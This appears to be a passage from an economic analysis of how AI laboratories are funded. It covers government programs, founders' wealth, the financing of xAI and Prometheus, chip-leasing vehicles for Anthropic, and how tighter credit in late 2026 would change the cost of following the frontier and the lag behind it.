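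The South Korean results also show how much people and methods matter. All four teams competed for the same public support, and LG and SK Telecom are far richer than Motif but did not outscore it. Motif joined only in February, yet it scored about 12 points above the other teams' average on the index. Its engineers designed the model's architecture and much of the underlying software. Motif had been building models before it joined, so the work took longer than its five months in the competition.

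Purpose probably matters most. None of the four programs aimed only to match the frontier. The Swiss team wanted an open and lawful model, the South Korean ministry wanted useful products and a domestic industry, and the European Commission wants computing capacity that many users can share. A government that cared only about the lag would probably give its money and chips to the strongest team for years. South Korea instead divided its support among several teams and then dropped the one with the highest benchmark score.

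China has the closest followers of the frontier, but they aren't clearly a success for state funding either. China's state AI fund put only about $150 million into DeepSeek's first round, much less than Liang Wenfeng or Tencent invested.

### How Elon Musk paid for xAI

Musk has funded two AI laboratories, the first of which was OpenAI, a nonprofit he helped found in 2015. By OpenAI's account, he gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million. In 2017 its leaders concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, more than they could raise in donations, and in 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money.

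Musk founded the second, xAI, in 2023. It sold more than $30 billion of shares in large funding rounds between May 2024 and January 2026. Its investors included Nvidia, sovereign funds from Abu Dhabi and Qatar, and other companies that Musk runs. Tesla, for example, paid $2 billion for xAI preferred stock, according to Phillips's *SpaceX Just Told the SEC What Could Crash Its Stock Overnight* (2026).

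In March 2025 xAI took over Musk's social network X, and in February 2026 his rocket company SpaceX bought xAI, paying in shares rather than cash. Because of the deal, xAI's accounts became public when SpaceX prepared to sell shares to investors. The table shows figures for the AI business, which includes X, in billions of dollars. They come from SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a version of its prospectus, except for capital expenditure, which comes from *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026) and Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* (2026).

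| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2.96 | 2.62 | 3.20 | 0.82 |
| Research and development | 0.19 | 1.18 | 5.06 | 2.38 |
| Operating loss | 3.97 | 1.56 | 6.36 | 2.47 |
| Capital expenditure | – | – | 12.73 | 7.72 |

The 2023 loss came almost entirely from writing off the value of the Twitter name after Musk renamed the network X. The later losses came mostly from AI. Research spending more than quadrupled in 2025, rising by $3.9 billion. Of that increase, $1.7 billion was chip depreciation, $1.4 billion was cloud computing and other infrastructure, and the remaining $0.8 billion was mainly staff costs.

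By the end of 2024 the business had recorded only $1.4 billion in research costs, some of them for X's own products. Two months later xAI released Grok 3, which briefly led on some benchmarks. xAI had therefore reached the frontier less than two years after Musk founded it. Doing so took more money than the recorded research costs show, because xAI had to pay for its chips in advance, while their cost is recorded gradually as they lose value.

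In 2025 SpaceX's AI business lost $1.24 billion before interest, taxes and depreciation and had $12.73 billion of capital expenditure, so it needed about $14 billion in cash. By the same measure, the satellite internet business Starlink had a surplus of $3.0 billion, and the rocket business had a shortfall of $3.2 billion. The rest of SpaceX therefore had nothing left for AI, and the $14 billion had to come from savings, investors, lenders and companies that lease out equipment.

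SpaceX had $29.1 billion of debt at the end of March 2026, and its cash had fallen from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion in three months. The journalist Akash Sriram reported that SpaceX's filing also listed more than $20 billion of lease obligations to related parties for AI equipment. SpaceX will still owe those payments if investors lose interest in AI.

SpaceX's AI business now gets some of its money from a rival, Anthropic. Anthropic's computing contract was worth $1.25 billion a month when SpaceX filed its prospectus, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*. Three months of that rent is more than the AI business earned in 2025. But Anthropic can leave at short notice, so SpaceX cannot rely on the money for long.

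Musk mostly raised capital rather than supplying it, but his fortune was still important to xAI because it gave investors confidence and let him move businesses and money between his companies. He also kept control, with 85.1 percent of SpaceX's votes, according to The Korea Herald's *SpaceX IPO filing lays bare losses and Musk control*.

### Jeff Bezos and Prometheus

Amazon founder Jeff Bezos also turned to investors for his AI company, Prometheus, though he probably could have funded it alone. Prometheus, which he runs with the scientist Vik Bajaj, launched in November 2025 with $6.2 billion. It later closed a $12 billion round at a valuation of $41 billion, according to The Decoder's *Jeff Bezos' AI startup Prometheus closes $12 billion round*. Bezos put in some of the money himself, alongside JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and BlackRock, according to StartupCafe's *Jeff Bezos atrage încă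 12 miliarde dolari pentru startup-ul AI Prometheus*.

Prometheus may have raised $12 billion in all or more than $18 billion, depending on whether the new round includes the original $6.2 billion. The Greek news site Newsbeast, citing the Financial Times, reported in April 2026 that it would.

Prometheus develops models for engineering, manufacturing and drug design, so it does not compete directly with the leaders' general models, and it is hard to measure how far behind it is. Bezos has said that much of the money will go to computing, especially to generate data. Even at $12 billion, the company has more than one and a half times what DeepSeek raised in its first round. It had not shown a product by the time of the new round.

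Bezos said in 2017 that he was selling about $1 billion of Amazon shares a year to fund his rocket company, Blue Origin. At today's prices, he could pay for a year near the frontier the same way. Liang's funding of DeepSeek is still the best example of a founder paying for a near-frontier laboratory before taking outside money.

### Why a fortune in shares is not cash

Most of the largest fortunes consist of shares in one or two companies. An owner can turn shares into cash by selling them or borrowing against them.

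Founders sometimes cannot sell their shares. Musk cannot sell his SpaceX shares for 366 days after the company's June 2026 public offering, according to Fortune (2026). The market price is based on trading in the 4 to 5 percent of stock that SpaceX sold in the offering, so Musk would probably have to accept a lower price if he later sold a much larger portion. A founder who sells also loses votes and may alarm other shareholders.

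The United States taxes long-term gains at up to 23.8 percent, and because a founder's shares usually cost him almost nothing, nearly all the proceeds of a sale are taxable. At the top rate, he has to sell about $1.3 billion of stock to spend $1 billion. The largest holders can still raise a great deal. Musk sold about $23 billion of Tesla shares in 2022, partly to buy Twitter, and Bezos sold about $13.5 billion of Amazon shares in 2024. Tesla's shares lost about two-thirds of their value in 2022, for several reasons besides Musk's sales, so he had to sell more shares to raise the same amount as the price fell.

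Borrowing avoids the tax and keeps the votes, but it exposes the founder to a fall in the share price. Suppose a founder borrows $10 billion against $50 billion of shares, and the lender can demand more collateral once the loan exceeds 35 percent of the shares' value. That happens if the shares fall 43 percent, to $28.6 billion. The founder then has to pledge more shares, repay part of the loan or let the lender sell some of the shares. If the shares fall 85 percent, as Z.ai's did in 2026, they are worth $7.5 billion, less than the loan.

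If a founder's wealth consists of AI shares, it falls just as investors become less willing to fund AI laboratories. Musk's stake in SpaceX and Liang's in DeepSeek carry this risk. Bezos is better protected because Amazon also earns money from shopping and ordinary cloud services, but its shares still depend partly on its AI spending. A founder can avoid the problem by selling shares before prices fall and keeping several years' budget in cash or government bonds.

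### How long each funder's money would last

Staying one year behind the leaders would take a K3-sized program, which costs an estimated $300 million to $700 million. Under the formula, staying four months behind would cost 26 to 36 percent of what the leaders spend, if a fixed level of capability gets 6 to 16 times cheaper a year. Anthropic spent on research compute at an annual rate of about $12 billion in the first half of 2026, so the follower would need $3.1 billion to $4.3 billion a year, or about $3.3 billion to $4.5 billion with staff and data. Anthropic's spending roughly doubled in the third quarter, which would double the follower's bill. But some followers with K3-sized budgets were only four to seven months behind, so the formula may overstate the cost of a short lag.

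The table assumes that each bill grows 3.5-fold a year, that the laboratory earns nothing, and that a euro is worth $1.15. The amounts for Musk and Bezos are what each would keep after tax from one year of share sales as large as Musk's in 2022 and Bezos's in 2024. The South Korean row assumes that one team gets the whole budget. The Abu Dhabi row counts everything its sovereign funds own, which no government would spend on one project. Even those assets would run out in five to seven years, which suggests costs cannot keep growing at this rate for long.

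| Funder | Money available | How long it pays for a one-year lag | How long it pays for a four-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | about $50M, including chip time | 1–2 months | less than a week |
| South Korea | $380M | 7–13 months | about 1 month |
| European Union, committed | about €1B | 14–22 months | 3–4 months |
| European Union, planned | up to €10B | 3.0–3.5 years | 1.4–1.7 years |
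| Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds | more than $1T | 6–7 years | about 5 years |
| Liang Wenfeng | $3B | 1.9–2.5 years | 8–11 months |
| Jeff Bezos | about $10B | 2.8–3.4 years | 1.4–1.6 years |
| Elon Musk | about $17.5B | 3.2–4.0 years | 1.8–2.1 years |

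## What tighter credit would slow, and for whom

Credit restraint is anything, deliberate or not, that makes it harder or more expensive to borrow money or sell shares for AI projects. It would slow more than the leaders' largest training runs, because some followers, including Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot, depend on investors. Even the large American platforms raised outside capital in the autumn of 2026. AI bonds and shares began to fall that October, which gives some evidence of whom lenders turn away first.

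### How credit reaches a training run

Most of the borrowing behind a training run pays for chips and data centers, which usually belong to someone other than the laboratory. Tighter credit therefore affects the run in several steps:

1. Lenders ask for more interest or lend less.
2. A cloud company or data-center developer orders fewer chips or postpones a building.
3. Months or years later, there is less computing to rent, and it costs more.
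4. The laboratory trains a smaller model, runs fewer experiments or waits.

A fall in share prices affects a laboratory faster than tighter credit does, because when it sells shares it immediately gets less money for the same stake. Staff paid partly in shares may also ask for more cash.

Higher interest adds surprisingly little to the price of computing. Suppose a cloud company borrows the whole $27,000 that an H800 costs with its servers and network, and repays the loan in equal yearly installments over five years. If the chip is available around the clock, the loan costs this much per chip-hour:

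- $0.75 at 7 percent interest
- $0.81 at 10 percent
- $0.97 at 17.5 percent

These rates are close to what AI borrowers faced in late 2026. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents Nvidia chips to AI developers, expected to pay 7 to 7.5 percent on its next loan secured by chips, while its unsecured bonds yielded about 17.5 percent, according to Reuters' *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*. Data center junk bonds, issued by borrowers with weaker credit ratings, yielded almost 10 percent, according to *KI-Schulden am Anleihemarkt* (2026). The difference between the lowest and highest rates amounts to 22 cents an hour, or 11 percent of a $2 hourly rent.

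Shortages raise rents much more than higher interest rates do. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that the price of a chip-hour had risen about 30 percent that year, and named demand from OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. A lender that refuses a cloud company a loan therefore hurts renters more than one that charges a higher interest rate, because without the loan the company cannot buy the chips.

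### The companies that buy chips for Anthropic

Some of the largest AI loans of 2026 went to special purpose vehicles, companies that exist only to own chips. Such a company borrows money, buys chips and networking equipment from Broadcom, and leases them to Anthropic. It repays its lenders with Anthropic's rent, and Anthropic does not owe the loan itself.

The first of these deals, Big Sky, raised $35 billion with financing from the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. Broadcom agreed to cover up to $29 billion of it if necessary, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). The second, Project North Star, raised $63 billion. Broadcom announced it on October 26, the day Anthropic published its prospectus, and expects to start delivering the chips in 2027.

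The $63 billion has two parts, though published figures for their sizes differ slightly:

| | Senior loans | Junior loans |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | about $42B to $43.5B | about $18B to $20B |
| Lenders | banks led by Bank of America, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley | Blackstone, with about $9B, and others |
| Order of repayment | first | after the senior loans |
| Broadcom's guarantee | yes | no |

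董 (2026), in *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资*, relays a Bloomberg report on how the guarantee works. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom pays

72.5% × lease payments still owed − price that the chips and racks fetch.

If Anthropic defaulted while owing $40 billion, Broadcom, which has guaranteed $29 billion of that debt, would pay whatever part of the $29 billion the sale of the equipment didn't cover. It would pay $9 billion if the equipment sold for $20 billion, and $19 billion if it sold for $10 billion. Broadcom considers a payment unlikely. But a crash bad enough to bankrupt Anthropic would probably also lower the price of used AI chips, so Broadcom would owe the most when its own business was suffering.

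The guarantee lets the senior lenders rely on Broadcom, a profitable company, as well as on Anthropic. Even so, the deal was hard to complete. Dina (2026) reported the talks on August 21 in *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips*. By October some banks were considering withdrawing, because interest rates had risen and they doubted that the return justified the risk. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, negotiated with them over the final weekend and promised higher interest and better protection against losses, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in wallstreetONLINE's *Broadcom bürgt für Anthropic*.

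To make room for these loans, the banks plan to sell about $21 billion of bonds to other investors, starting as early as the first quarter of 2027. They have already agreed to cap the interest rate, so if market rates rise far enough, they will have to sell at a loss or keep the loans. Banks that keep them can lend less to other projects. Moody's, the credit-rating agency, warned that the risk to Broadcom would grow if the company did several such deals in a short time.

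SpaceX is using its own credit to lease about $40 billion of chips and servers. An Apollo affiliate will buy the equipment and lease it to SpaceX for a little over five years from delivery, starting in the first half of 2027, according to Sriram's *SpaceX enters $40 billion deal with Apollo for AI chip financing*. SpaceX will pay quarterly in advance, at a fixed interest rate that the two sides had not yet agreed on. CoinGape's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Signs Massive $40 Billion GPU Deal With Apollo* (2026) reported that Musk said SpaceX could borrow because it had an investment-grade rating and income from satellites and rocket launches. His AI business loses money, so lenders are in effect relying on the rest of the company to cover the payments.

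Anthropic is also taking on more of the upfront cost. In some cases, it will buy the chips and equip data centers that other companies operate, according to Tully. Chips and other equipment account for about 80 percent of a data center's cost, so this approach takes far more cash than renting.

### Who raised money and who delayed

By early December lenders were charging some AI borrowers much more than others. Reuters examined 110 bonds that mature between 2029 and 2033 and measured the *spread*, the extra interest that a borrower pays above a safe benchmark such as US government bonds. The median spread had changed as follows over three months:

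| Borrower | Rise in spread, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 |
| Chipmakers | 0.30 |
| Data-center projects | 1.18 |
| Oracle | 1.78 |
| CoreWeave, unsecured bonds | 5.57 |

For the four large platforms, the rise adds only $15 million a year to the cost of $10 billion in new bonds. They still have to pay the high benchmark rate, though. Ten-year US government bonds yielded about 5.08 percent on December 3, according to *Rechenzentrums-Anleihen* (2026). Oracle pays much more than the other platforms because its debt is far larger than the cash it generates.

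Investors also treated similar data centers differently depending on the tenant. Spreads rose by 0.61 points for Black Pearl Compute, which leases a data center to Amazon, and by 2.90 points for the Helios campus, which Galaxy leases to CoreWeave. *Rechenzentrums-Anleihen* interprets the difference as worry about whether the tenant can keep paying. Investors would probably have the same worry about a data center leased to an unprofitable laboratory, unless a company with strong credit guaranteed the rent.

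The table lists what some of the main borrowers did between October and early December. The figures for Lambda, a cloud company, come from the Wall Street Journal, as cited by 董. Those for Amazon and the postponed listings come from *KI-Schulden am Anleihemarkt*.

| Borrower | What it did | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom's vehicle for Anthropic | raised $63B | higher interest than first offered, with Broadcom's guarantee |
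| SpaceX | agreed to lease about $40B of equipment | interest rate still open in October |
| Meta | announced a $97.5B share plan | 6.5% dividend on the preferred stock |
| Amazon | offered $13B of bonds convertible into shares | interest rate not yet set on December 1 |
| CoreWeave | ruled out more unsecured debt through 2027 at current yields | 7 to 7.5% on its next chip-backed loan |
| Lambda's Kansas City data center | tried to sell about $300M of bonds | few buyers, although the yield had roughly doubled |
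| Firmus, SB Energy and AirTrunk | postponed their stock-market listings | – |

The largest deals went through, while Morgan Stanley struggled to sell one of the smallest, for a Lambda project. Anthropic's chip vehicle had a guarantor, and SpaceX, Meta and Amazon had other businesses that could reassure lenders. Lambda's project had much less to offer them.

By late October OpenAI had also postponed its listing until 2027, Hindustan Times reported. AI shares were already falling that month, which may have contributed, though OpenAI could have decided earlier.

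Tighter credit had not yet reduced the number of chips that CoreWeave planned to buy. The company raised its planned 2026 capital expenditure from $35–39 billion to $37–39 billion because it expected to deliver equipment to customers sooner (RTTNews, *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss*, 2026). This is weak evidence about later years, because borrowers had arranged much of the money for 2026 before October, and the chips financed in October arrive in 2027.

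Data center delays can also make a developer's next loan more expensive, because the developer starts collecting rent later. S&P Global Ratings downgraded Edged Compute's bonds in November after delays in power transmission pushed the opening of its Chicago data center into 2028.

### Why a squeeze might affect only the largest runs

Followers use so few of the world's AI chips that they don't need lenders to finance new data centers. Epoch AI estimated that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, and that data centers were running 12 million to 16 million of them. A research program built around a model the size of Kimi K3 needs about 25,000 H800s all year, if it spends like Z.ai. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, so that is about 0.2 percent of the chips in use.

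The leaders, by contrast, need a growing share of all AI chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's computing capacity had grown about fourfold a year while the world's grew threefold. In its simple illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and both companies keep growing at OpenAI's rate while the world's capacity keeps growing threefold. Their combined share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry produces chips.

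To keep its computing growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. The large platforms already spend more on capital assets than their businesses bring in, so the money for further growth at the frontier would have to come from lenders, shareholders or very fast growth in AI revenue.

Even a severe squeeze would slow this growth rather than stop it. The world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of it was new at the end of the year. If the industry installed the same amount in each of the next two years, the stock would still grow by 67 percent in the first and 40 percent in the second. Growth would be faster if the same money bought better chips.

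Tighter credit for the leaders could help followers at first, because if OpenAI and Anthropic rented fewer chips, others could rent them for less. But Anthropic has to pay for most of its contracted capacity even if the capacity goes unused, so it would save little by cutting back. Rents would fall sharply only if a leader failed or sublet capacity it could not use.

### Laboratories without profits may run short first

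Nervous investors usually avoid the companies that depend most on future revenue, which among AI developers are often the smaller ones. Revenue covered only a small part of MiniMax's and Z.ai's expenses in 2025, while Anthropic's customers paid for its research in the first half of 2026. Tighter credit could therefore stop an independent laboratory from developing a $500 million model while Meta continued with a $5 billion one.

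The collapse of Z.ai's share price and the informal pause on new listings in China support this objection. A laboratory that needed to go public that winter would have had few other ways to raise the money.

Tighter credit may affect laboratories less than this suggests. Reuters found that lenders were wary mainly of companies that build data centers, and treated model makers and chip sellers more favorably. Tighter credit also affects a laboratory only when it needs new money. The money Moonshot raised in May 2026 would last until at least late 2027 even if its costs grew as fast as the leaders', and DeepSeek's would last longer. Six months of tight credit would hardly affect either company, but two years would force Moonshot to shrink, find a richer owner or earn much more from customers.

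Tighter credit would affect independent laboratories more than followers as a group. Tencent, Alibaba and Xiaomi could keep funding AI development from the profits of their other businesses, and could hire researchers from any laboratory that ran out of money. There would be fewer followers, and more of them would belong to large companies, but the best might be no further behind the frontier.

### Followers rent from clouds that borrow

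A follower that never borrows may still depend on a company that does. CoreWeave had about $47 billion of debt in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). It paid $846 million in interest, four times its operating income. Its customers include OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, according to its results (CoreWeave, 2026). It had 1.7 gigawatts of power capacity running and contracts for 4.6, so it still has to equip and pay for nearly two-thirds of its contracted capacity.

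With unsecured bonds so expensive, CoreWeave is turning to its customers for money. It expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months, almost a quarter of its planned 2026 capital expenditure. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia should fund most of its spending in 2027. He also said the company could sell all its capacity immediately but was holding some back.

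This favors customers with cash. A large platform or a well-funded leader can pay a year in advance and get the chips, while a small laboratory that pays by the month has to compete for whatever is left at the current price. The leaders have also reserved much of the future computing capacity. Between December 2025 and June 2026, Anthropic's signed leases that had not yet started rose from about $50 billion to $321 billion.

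CoreWeave reported that rents for its older chips, including the Hopper generation that the H800 belongs to, had risen 30 to 50 percent in a quarter. If a follower's rent rose that much, a year of K3-sized development with Z.ai's spending pattern would cost $810 million to $900 million instead of about $680 million. Most of the rise in rents probably came before the October sell-off, so strong demand explains it better than tight credit. Tight credit would raise rents later, in 2027 or 2028, when the data centers that developers could not finance in 2026 would have opened.

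Dependence on clouds mostly makes following more expensive. A follower needs so few chips that it can usually find them if it pays enough, and the extra $130 million to $220 million a year would be a far greater burden for Z.ai than for Tencent. Chinese developers are also partly insulated from the American bond market. DeepSeek, for example, is buying Huawei chips with money it has already raised.

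### How slower leaders change the follower's bill

If credit restraint slows the leaders, followers have a nearer target but less to learn. The formula for the follower's bill can separate these two effects. For a lag L of less than a year, the bill one year from now is

F × a^(1 − L) ÷ d^L,

where F is again the cost of the leaders' final run today, *a* its yearly growth and *d* the yearly fall in the cost of a fixed level. The exponent 1 − L is there because the follower copies a model that the leaders released L years earlier. With a lag of four months, it copies the model of eight months from now.

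Suppose the leaders' run costs $1 billion today, *d* is 3 and the lag is four months. If the leaders' costs go on growing 3.5-fold a year, the follower's bill a year from now is

$1 billion × 3.5^(2/3) ÷ 3^(1/3) ≈ $1.60 billion.

If tighter credit cuts the growth to twofold, the bill is

$1 billion × 2^(2/3) ÷ 3^(1/3) ≈ $1.10 billion,

which is 31 percent lower. The follower also gets less for its money, because it is matching a weaker model. The model that leaders would have released in eight months now takes them ten and a half, and the follower's version comes two and a half months later too.

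The calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate, but they might not, because finding better methods takes experiments, which need compute. A leading company short of money may cut experiments before it cuts its largest run. On a flat research budget, a company that uses a tenth of its research compute for final runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, could make its final run 3.5 times larger for one year by raising that share to about a third. Another such increase would need more than the whole budget. In the first year of a squeeze, the largest runs could therefore grow as planned while the research behind later models slowed.

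The next table shows the follower's bill a year from now for different values of *d*, which applies to both the leaders' and the follower's methods.

| Leaders' cost growth | *d* = 3 | *d* = 2 | *d* = 1 (no progress) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold a year | $1.60B | $1.83B | $2.31B |
| 2-fold a year | $1.10B | $1.26B | $1.59B |

If both rates fall to twofold, the follower saves 21 percent instead of 31. If algorithmic progress stopped, the saving would almost disappear. If the leaders kept enlarging their final runs but cut experiments, so that only *d* fell to 2, the follower's bill would rise by 14 percent.

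How much *d* would fall is unknown. Followers run their own experiments, publish methods and learn from each other, so progress does not depend entirely on the leaders. A lower *d* would also matter little to a follower four months behind, but much more to one a year behind. That follower's bill in a year is F ÷ *d*, so a drop in *d* from 3 to 2 throughout the year would raise it by half, from $333 million to $500 million. Slower spending by the leaders would not lower this bill in the first year, because the follower is copying today's model.

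### A later frontier and a narrower lead

Credit restraint that affected only the largest runs would slow progress at the frontier. In the formula's terms, the leaders' progress in a year is *a* × *d*, or 10.5 when *a* is 3.5 and *d* is 3. If *a* fell to 2, the product would be 6, and the leaders would need almost 16 months to make the progress they would otherwise have made in 12. If *d* also fell to 2, they would need about 20 months. These figures leave out cheaper hardware, which would shorten the delays slightly.

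Whether the lead would narrow depends on what the followers could spend. The table shows the lag after a year for a follower that starts four months behind, with *d* set to 3.

| Follower's spending | Lag if leaders' costs grow 3.5-fold | Lag if leaders' costs grow 2-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 3.5-fold | 4 months | 1.5 months |
| Grows 2-fold | 6.9 months | 5.2 months |
| Stays flat | 10.4 months | 9.9 months |

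A follower with its own source of money could keep raising its budget 3.5-fold and almost catch up. It would probably still be about three months behind, based on Anson Ho's estimate of how long training alone takes. It would also need chips, which are harder for some Chinese companies to get than money.

If the squeeze affected followers as much as leaders, the lag would grow to 5.2 months. The difference in capability would stay the same, but it would take longer to close because everyone would be progressing more slowly. If investors cut the follower off from new money and its budget stayed flat, it would be almost ten months behind after a year, about as far as without a squeeze.

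Followers with a longer lag would wait longer to benefit. One that started a year behind and raised its spending 3.5-fold each year would still be a year behind after the first year, because it would be copying models from before credit tightened. After the second year, its lag would be about eight months.

Restraining only the top training runs would therefore delay the frontier and narrow the lead, provided that self-funded followers kept increasing their budgets and could get chips. In late 2026, however, lenders were hardest on companies with high debts and little income, while the leaders and large platforms continued to raise tens of billions of dollars. If that pattern lasted, the frontier would be delayed only to the extent that more expensive credit slowed data center construction, and the independent followers would fall further behind.

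If tighter credit held the leaders' cost growth to twofold for one year, and growth then returned to 3.5-fold a year, new models would continue to arrive about three months later than without the squeeze. Followers that had narrowed their lag during the squeeze would keep that gain only if their own spending then grew as fast as the leaders'.
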